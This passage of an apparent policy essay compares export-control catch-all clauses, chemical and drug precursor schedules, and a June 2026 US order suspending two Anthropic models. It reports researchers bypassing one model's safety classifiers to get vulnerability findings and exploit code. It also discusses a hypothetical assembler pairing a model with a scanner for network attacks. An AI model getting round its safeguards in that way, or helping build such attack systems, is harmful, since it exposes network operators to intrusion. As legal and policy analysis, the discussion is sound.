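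A developer that seeks a release based on its intentions needs documents from the time of development to prove them. Finished products do not qualify for this release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, says the "peculiarly responsible" condition is the entire definition for finished products.

Suppose a control list had an entry for autonomous network-attack systems and the software specially designed for them. The definition of "specially designed" would first catch the assembler's scanner, because it is software for use with such a system, and then release it, because the same program already works in ordinary security products. It would also release a general-purpose scaffold, but a module that the assembler wrote only to link the attack tools would probably stay controlled. This approach works well for aircraft, where the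 sensitive part is often unusual, but it doesn't help much with a combination whose parts are all ordinary.

The EU list already covers some intrusion software. A finished system might therefore need an export licence even though none of its parts does.

### What a catch-all clause contains

A catch-all clause depends mainly on an item's use, its user and what the exporter knows, and far less on the item's description. The main US clauses are in part 744 of the export regulations, which BIS publishes as *Control Policy* (2024). The EU's are in Articles 4 and 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021).

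| Element | US part 744 | EU Article 4 | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Almost anything subject to US export rules | Any unlisted dual-use item | Unlisted items specially designed for covert surveillance |
| End use | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and drones, with later additions | The same kinds of weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods | Internal repression, or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
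| End user | Named organisations and, for some countries, military users | No separate list | No separate list |
| Knowledge | The exporter knows, or BIS has informed it | Officials have informed the exporter, or it is aware and must notify them | The same, with awareness based on the exporter's own checks |

The later US additions include certain uses of advanced chips in data centres.

The EU clauses apply to items intended "in their entirety or in part" for a prohibited use. A company that supplies one valve for a chemical weapons plant may need a licence even if every other part comes from elsewhere. Officials don't have to show that the valve itself is dangerous or list the combinations that would make it so.

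Neither list of prohibited purposes includes breaking into the networks of ordinary companies, so a legislature would have to add that purpose to cover the assembler's network tool. US export rules also generally don't apply to software that anyone can download freely, and the developer of an open-weight model has no particular customer whose purpose it could check.

### Who has to know, and who has to ask

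An official notice puts the least burden on the seller. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a prohibited use, it can send a company an is-informed letter, of the kind Anthropic received in June 2026, to notify it that a licence is now required. The company need not have suspected anything, and officials don't have to amend a list or a threshold. They could in principle write to the company that rents computers to a worrying assembler, however little compute went into the assembler's model, but only if they already know about that customer.

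Without a notice, an American exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. The US definition includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them, for example by telling the sales staff not to ask questions. BIS guidance requires an exporter to ask further questions only when there is a warning sign, such as a product that doesn't suit the customer's business.

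In the EU, an exporter who is aware of a prohibited use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists 16 states that have done this for Article 4, including Belgium, where only two regions have. The 11 states not listed include Germany and France, which together granted about two-thirds of the EU's individual export licences by value in 2024.

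Suppose a trading company orders specialised pumps that it has no obvious reason to need. The seller suspects a prohibited use but has no proof. An Austrian seller needs a licence on that suspicion alone, while a German seller needs one only if officials contact it or it learns more. An American seller has to follow up the warning sign, and then needs a licence if the facts point to a high probability of a prohibited use.

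A good argument for the suspicion standard is that the seller often sees an odd order before any official does. But a cautious company may turn away honest customers, particularly from countries its staff know little about, while a less scrupulous one can say that nothing seemed suspicious. Officials may have intelligence that no company could obtain, which is a reason to prefer notices, though they can't send a notice about a sale they have never heard of.

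Article 5 requires more of exporters. The law firm Bird & Bird describes it as imposing due diligence obligations, and in October 2024 the Commission published guidelines that take exporters through the checks. Ten member states have added the suspicion standard. But the clause covers only items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems, according to the EU definition reproduced in Respectus' *EU*. A general network scanner would probably fall outside it, whatever the buyer planned to do with it.

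### Iraq's four furnaces

In 1990 Iraq was about to receive four American furnaces, supposedly for making artificial limbs for people wounded in war. According to testimony published as the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, the furnaces together would have formed a production line far beyond what artificial limbs required. US officials thought this line would have been better for making atomic bomb and missile parts than the equipment at America's own nuclear weapons laboratories. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in crates.

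The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns for strict controls, blames a rule change on 1 July 1990, when Cocom, an export control group made up of Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO, dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment. The White House still stopped the sale to Iraq at the last minute, because officials had learned both what Iraq was buying and what it said the equipment was for, and the two didn't match. Last-minute White House decisions are not a practical way to handle thousands of orders.

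Around the time of the Gulf War, US officials found that Iraq had also used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *"Catch All" Controls*, a Commerce Department speech, gives this as the reason for the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which established the modern US catch-all. Many items had come off the control lists with the end of the Cold War, and the government wanted to keep the trade benefits without supplying another weapons programme like Iraq's.

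The George H. W. Bush administration announced the initiative on 13 December 1990. In the same announcement, it approved supercomputers for Brazil and India and a slightly less powerful machine for China. In *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*, the Wisconsin Project objects that the Brazilian computer was for an aircraft company with a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles. The White House had attached strict safeguards meant to keep the computers in peaceful civilian use. The two sides disagreed about whether to believe the buyer, which is still hard to decide under a catch-all clause.

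According to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, some American industry groups and Commerce officials feared that the initiative would block billions of dollars in sales. A clause in one country also achieves little if the buyer can order the same pump from another. The United States therefore took its proposal in December 1990 to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical weapons materials. In a statement in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), the administration promised to press its allies on missile and nuclear exports as well.

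The European Community adopted its own catch-all in its first dual-use regulation, in December 1994. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, held a workshop on catch-all controls in 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS. The main supplier groups did not add catch-all provisions to their guidelines until about 2002 to 2004, more than a decade after the furnaces.

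### How often the EU uses its clauses

Published EU data show how rarely member states grant licences for unlisted items. The figures below come from the 2026 report's data annex and the European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2025). The second and third rows are sums of the national figures.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual export licences | 17,072 | 18,549 |
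| Licences for unlisted items under catch-all clauses | 219, worth €55 million | 161, worth €263 million |
| Licences for items that only national measures control | 115, worth €1.06 billion | 223, worth €2.95 billion |
| Denials of all kinds | 813, worth €0.98 billion | 487, worth €0.2 billion |

In 2024, member states granted one catch-all licence for about every 115 ordinary individual licences. Germany, which grants more individual licences than any other member state, reported no catch-all licences in 2022 or 2024. Thirteen French licences made up more than half of the 2024 value, so the rise since 2022 is weak evidence about general practice. Fewer countries supplied figures for 2022, so the two years are also not fully comparable.

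These numbers count approved exports, but the clauses exist mainly to stop exports. A company that gets a notice may cancel the sale, and then neither a licence nor a denial appears in the table. The published denials are also less informative than they could be because the Commission doesn't separate listed from unlisted items. So the data can't show how many dangerous purchases the clauses prevent. They do show that catch-all licensing hasn't overwhelmed officials with paperwork, as a clause covering almost any item might have done. In 2024, the EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering its dual-use controls.

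Article 5 was written to cover cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU list, but few export applications appear to concern such items. In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, approved 293 and refused 13. The published breakdown by type accounts for 312 of the applications, all apparently for listed items such as telephone interception systems, which would leave at most eight for unlisted items. The clause may have deterred some sellers from applying, and exporters may seldom conclude, after checking their own customers, that a customer plans to violate human rights.

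The European Commission's earlier *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) recorded 39 licences for listed cyber-surveillance items in 2020 and 32 denials. Denials were therefore much more common relative to approvals in the year before Article 5 took effect. The Commission has since changed how it collects the data, so this comparison can't establish that officials have become more lenient.

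### The Khan network and ordinary workshops

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, first organised purchases for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later helped to sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Their parts must be precise, but many resemble those of ordinary industrial equipment, and a competent workshop can make some from drawings without knowing what they are for.

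Pakistan's early purchases show how a control list can lead a buyer to seek smaller components. In 1978, the British government tightened its controls on inverters after a British company had supplied some that could drive centrifuges. Pakistani buyers then looked for common electronic parts that engineers in Pakistan could build into inverters, and obtained some in Canada. Each part had many other uses, so only someone who knew about the whole project had a reason to stop the sale.

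The network later divided its work among companies and middlemen in several countries. An engineering firm in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and said afterwards it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The buyer reached the firm through an intermediary in Dubai. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010, and a European or American catch-all clause would not have applied to the sale, however well drafted.

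American and British intelligence services had been following the network, and in October 2003 officials diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port. They found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. As with the Iraqi furnaces, officials stopped the shipment because they knew its purpose. But Khan's suppliers had already been trading for many years, and governments with some knowledge of the network had let it continue while they learned more.

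An assembler needs middlemen less than Khan did. A centrifuge maker has to get each part from a supplier who might notice something odd about the order. Someone who downloads a model and a scanner doesn't place an order, and the only supplier likely to deal with them is the one renting out the computers.

### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, investigators took apart captured and crashed Russian weapons and found large numbers of Western electronic components. Many were mass-market parts that also go into cars and household appliances. The EU had imposed an arms embargo on Russia in 2014, so for almost eight years before the invasion, officials could use the catch-all clause to require licences for unlisted parts meant for Russian weapons.

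The catch-all clause's weakness was that sellers often didn't know where the parts would end up. A chip manufacturer sells in bulk to distributors, who resell to other companies, sometimes in countries that haven't joined the sanctions. A buyer for the Russian arms industry may be several sales removed from the manufacturer. Some resellers surely knew or guessed. But a clause that depends on the exporter's knowledge does little if the exporter honestly doesn't know and the clause doesn't cover the reseller who does.

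The European Commission worked with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States on a list of Common High Priority Items, based on goods found in Russian weapons in Ukraine or needed to make and use those weapons. Because the list identifies about 50 types of goods by customs code, customs officers can recognise them from a declaration without knowing about weapons, and sellers know which ordinary products require extra care.

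In June 2024 the EU adopted sanctions that require companies selling the priority items on this list outside the EU to assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia and to take steps to reduce it. This makes it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, and limits the burden to a small group of products. But the requirement came more than two years into the full-scale war. In September 2024 the Commission was still publishing guidance on how to recognise Russian evasion, which suggests that many parts were getting through.

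Britain widened its catch-all control in May 2022. According to the UK government, the revised military end-use control covered unlisted items used by the military, police or security forces of an embargoed country, or by anyone acting for them. Because this purpose is so broad, officials no longer have to connect a component with a particular weapon, though they still have to find out who the customer is.

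### Why catch-all clauses turn into lists

Once officials have learned from a few cases that a product matters, naming it is easier than waiting for each seller to become suspicious. In August 2022 the US government notified the chip company Nvidia that two of its most advanced processors required export licences, and in October it published a general rule that covered such chips based on their performance. Article 5 of the EU regulation includes a similar step. If all member states agree that the same kind of surveillance export needs a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations.

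National lists are also growing. The first EU compilation, in October 2023, contained Spanish and Dutch controls on emerging technologies, and the Commission added French ones in September 2024. Under Article 10, a member state can require a licence based on an entry in another member state's list. The latest compilation appeared in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). In 2024, licences under national measures were worth about eleven times as much as those under the catch-all clauses.

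Some of these national entries did not start as catch-all cases. Governments also wrote them because international supplier groups had been slow to agree on new controls. Companies have a good reason to prefer a list, since they can check a product once instead of judging every customer, and officials can enforce it without proving what anyone knew. In July 2026 the Commission asked the public whether the whole regulation was still fit for purpose, with responses due by 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

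A list made from past cases works best when the products on it are hard to replace. Few companies can build a leading-edge chip or a large vacuum furnace, so an entry for either may stay useful for years. But if officials listed a scanning program because it had supplied the missing step in several network attacks, a programmer could write a substitute within days.

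## The June 2026 export order against two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a catch-all clause to control access to an AI model for the first time. It sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours both were unavailable worldwide.

### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work.

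Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination "or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto,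 a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's researchers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order did not affect its other models.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 so that a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could name the organisations that would use it.

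Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists the three promises Anthropic made in return: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

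### What the two sides dispute

The letters and the shutdown are well documented, but accounts of the days before 12 June conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's version. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An anonymous official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

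The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, declined to confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. There is less support for a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

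Anthropic's main reply was that other models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

These tests are relevant evidence, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot of business at stake. It did not say how much help the other models received, and the same question was the main objection to AISLE's similar comparison in April. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had produced, and the bypass might have worked for other requests. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and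 the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, because Kessler named the same centre when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, however common. The second approach is easier to administer, and Hoefer fairly argues that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But it would also have required letters about GPT-5.5 and several other models, which the government reportedly had no plans to send. The first approach could justify singling out Fable 5 only if officials were worried about the unrestricted model behind its safeguards, and not just the flaws Amazon reported.

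### A clause about military intelligence

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of the US catch-all. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* contains the clause, which lets BIS send such a letter about "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries.

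The section covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use must support such an organisation and involve military items, for example by developing or repairing them.

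None of this describes the student in Boston or the customer in Toronto. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a former State Department legal adviser writes that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about chip sales to China but had never sent one this broad.

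The government's best answer is the word "diversion" in the clause. A Russian officer would be unlikely to open an account under the GRU's name and could easily use one registered in Canada. If Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, any foreign account might belong to a military-intelligence service. But the same officer could also use an American's account, which the order did not restrict. The argument therefore supports checking users' identities more than it supports restricting them by nationality.

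### A technology that must first be identified

The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section directs the commerce secretary to establish "appropriate controls" on emerging and foundational technologies. The text on FindLaw allows interim controls, such as notifying someone that a licence is required, so an is-informed letter fits the statute well as a method.

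However, the secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to lead a regular process, including a period for public comment, in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

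Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, since section 744.22(b) does not mention such a review. But section 4817 appears to require the identification before any control, including an interim one. The government could reply that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for a long public process. That is a sensible reason to have written the section differently, but it is hard to reconcile with the text Congress enacted.

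### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both grounds also require an export or transfer to license. Sending a copy of the model's weights to another country would be the simplest case. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers weights the clearest fit for these rules, but a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Ordinary users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

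Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a release of the model. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology does not release it, because the technology stays hidden. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, likewise did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

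In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Critics of the order argue that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had the power. The inference is reasonable but weak, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing powers, and this vote was in only one chamber.

The government could reply that access to Fable 5 would eventually amount to a transfer through distillation. Someone who trains another model on enough of Fable 5's answers might reproduce part of its ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic would find this argument hard to dismiss, since it has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities by questioning them systematically.

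*Harvard Law Review* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule covers only source code, so sharing object code doesn't count as a release. By the same reasoning, a model's answers shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use them to distill the model.

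The analogy works well for foreign nationals inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending a program out of the country can be an export even in object code. Still, distillation takes a very large number of questions, so a limit on how many each customer could ask would have addressed it more precisely than a ban on all questions.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that helped a foreign user build such software might then itself be an export, and the user does receive the answer. If Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. This theory matches the danger officials described. But Lutnick's letter named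 the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

Congress also left Commerce a lot of discretion by using the vague words "appropriate" and "unacceptable," and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. Anthropic itself had provided some of the evidence. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and when it released Fable 5 it said that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually. But discretion to judge a risk is different from discretion to decide what an export is. Congress seems to have accepted BIS's deemed-export rule, so BIS may have some room to extend the definition, but a private letter that contradicts its published opinions is a poor way to do it.

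### The lawsuit and the response in Congress

A lawsuit filed on 23 June in the federal court in Washington could have settled much of this. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's claim that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute protects from control.

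Commerce lifted the order a week later, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling. Courts often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in effect, but Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing this one.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether Commerce would turn the order into a general rule, with public comment.

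Commerce has since published no general rule on models. In November it instead removed ECCN 4E091, its only control-list entry for model weights. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* infers that the action against Anthropic influenced this decision. The timing makes that plausible, though OpenAI described the limited release as part of its ongoing work with the government. Members of Congress have since introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

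Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still control models more precisely by putting those above stated technical limits into ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. But BIS would have to set those limits for a model, and the danger in June did not come from the model alone.

### Model, access and bypass

The capability that worried officials required the underlying model, access to Anthropic's servers and a way round the safeguards. Removing any one of the three would have prevented it. Lutnick's order named the model and cut off access, while the eventual solution was to block the bypass with a new classifier trained by Anthropic. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

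When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities. If those vulnerabilities were the danger, neither the order nor the classifier removed it. If the danger was the full ability of Mythos, the order had a clearer purpose, but Amazon's report was only indirect evidence of that danger.

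The order also left an assembler with many substitutes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and anyone could connect them to a scaffold and a scanner. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Those buyers often had to wait for someone to develop a competing product, but a programmer can switch models by changing a few lines of a scaffold. The replacement may perform worse on long tasks.

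Commerce could act so quickly because one company ran both models on its own servers. The assembler in the running example has a downloaded copy, which would keep working even if Commerce sent a letter to the model's developer.

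## Precursor schedules

Many ingredients in chemical weapons and illegal drugs are also used to make medicines, dyes, plastics and fertilisers, so governments can't ban them outright. They may not learn that someone has combined them until people fall ill. Laws usually sort these chemicals into lists, called schedules, and attach different duties to each. Every schedule leaves something out, and the laws differ mainly in how they deal with the omissions.

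### Two layers in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended purpose. Article II covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its terms broadly. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity.

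The words "types and quantities" let officials judge a purpose without proving anyone's intent. If a laboratory says it is testing gas masks, a few grams of nerve agent would fit that purpose, but five tonnes would not. The test is less useful for small amounts, since a few grams could also be enough for a murder.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a group that wasn't on any schedule at the time. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of its purpose. Chlorine isn't on any schedule either, since water companies use it every day. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon in the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The purpose criterion made the use of both chemicals clearly unlawful, but it didn't prevent either attack.

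Inspectors can learn little from a rule this broad about where to go, so the treaty also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what companies must declare and which plants inspectors can visit. The treaty's *Annex on Chemicals* sets the criteria for listing. According to the Indian National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*, verification also covers some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

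| Group | Main reasons for listing | Yearly amount at which a site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or a structure close to that of a listed chemical | 100 grams for research and medical laboratories, with a national limit of 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 | High toxicity, or a role in the final stage of making certain listed chemicals | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
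| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, toxicity or a role as a precursor, despite large-scale commercial production | 30 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | None, since no one lists them individually | Generally 200 tonnes |

The rules depend on concentration as well as quantity. Companies generally don't have to declare mixtures that contain 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Under a separate limit, a factory that produces a dangerous chemical as an unavoidable by-product doesn't count as a weapons factory if the by-product makes up no more than 3% of its total output and the factory is subject to declaration and inspection.

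None of these limits makes a weapon legal. Someone who keeps two kilograms of an unlisted poison for an attack has nothing to declare but still possesses a chemical weapon, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical intended for such use. Like the schedules, a training compute threshold determines who must report, but AI law has no equivalent of that criterion.

Computer crime law comes closest to filling that gap. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise making or obtaining a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as hacking, if the person intends to commit one. It protects authorised security testing. The assembler's finished system might well qualify, and prosecutors could then act before an intrusion. But the scanner has mostly lawful uses, so it probably wouldn't meet the "primarily" test. The chemical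 treaty, by contrast, covers an ordinary ingredient as soon as someone intends it for a weapon.

### Key components

A binary chemical weapon keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until shortly before use, when they react to form the poison. If the Chemical Weapons Convention covered only the finished poison, a country could store the two chemicals in different depots and deny having a weapon. Article II prevents this by covering chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately".

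It also singles out a "key component", the precursor that does most to make the final product poisonous and that reacts quickly with the other chemicals. Under the treaty text on the *Order of destruction*, a country that destroys some of the key component in its stockpile must also destroy a matching amount of the other component, based on the weight ratio in the actual weapon.

Suppose, with an invented ratio, that a weapon contains three kilograms of the other component for every two of the key component. A country that must destroy 200 tonnes of the key component must also destroy 300 tonnes of the other. If it declared 340 tonnes of the other component, it must destroy the extra 40 during the first two years of destruction. The rule works well for an ordinary ingredient because the amount of the dangerous one determines how much of the ordinary one officials need to worry about.

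In the running example, the model is probably the key component because it chooses the next step in an attack, while the assembler could replace the scanner fairly easily. But no fixed amount of computing power makes a given model dangerous. In AISI's experiments, the same models kept solving more cyber tasks as the token budget rose.

### Drug ingredients in international trade

International drug law has no equivalent of the general purpose criterion and relies more heavily on lists. Article 12 of the 1988 UN Convention against drug trafficking requires members to take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent diversion, the movement of listed chemicals from lawful trade to illegal laboratories. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the treaty, proposes chemicals for the convention's two tables, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on them.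 A new listing takes effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

The main tool is a notice that the exporting country sends to the importing country before a shipment leaves. Officials in the importing country can then check whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs that amount. According to INCB's *Precursors* (2025), 145 countries regularly use its online system for these notices.

The system had a success in March 2025, when authorities stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor. Mishra (2026) reports INCB's estimate that this amount could have produced between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. According to a press release from the United Nations in Ukraine, the chemical had come under international control only in December 2024. Listing a chemical can therefore help quickly when it passes through ordinary trade, where someone has to fill in an export form.

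National reporting is weaker. Members must send INCB a yearly account of seizures, newly identified chemicals and methods of diversion. INCB needs these accounts to decide what to list next. Only 81 of the 191 member states had submitted theirs by the June 2024 deadline, and only 115 had by November.

### Cold medicine and the shared register

American methamphetamine makers long relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe how Congress extended controls on these chemicals in stages. A 1988 law covered only bulk powder, and a 1993 law added ephedrine products such as tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on retail medicines but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers switched to whatever Congress had left unregulated.

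Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted shop sales of these medicines. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then set national rules, which took effect during 2006:

- a shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams of the ingredient in a day
- a customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days
- the shop must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check identification and record each sale in a logbook

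The daily limit is easy for a shop to apply, but the 30-day limit depends on what other shops have sold. Someone who buys 3.6 grams at each of five shops has bought 18 grams, twice the 30-day limit, but each logbook records a single sale within the daily limit. With paper logbooks, police could discover the excess only by collecting all five and comparing the names. Some departments did this and visited the homes of people whose names kept appearing.

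Many states later joined the National Precursor Log Exchange, an electronic register that medicine manufacturers pay for. A cashier enters the customer's ID, and the system adds up that person's purchases at every participating shop before the sale goes through. The limit then applies to each person's total across those shops, as Congress intended.

Even a shared register only adds up purchases made under one name, so several people buying for the same laboratory can each stay below the 9-gram limit. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2013 that electronic tracking helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratory incidents. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split cash payments, and a cloud company that limited computing hours per account would have it too.

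### What happened to drug production and use

Two studies measured the effects of cutting off methamphetamine ingredients at different points in the supply chain. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, examined a federal operation in mid-1995 that closed two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors methamphetamine producers used nationally. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg examined the later limits on retail sales.

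| | 1995 supply interruption | Retail limits from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
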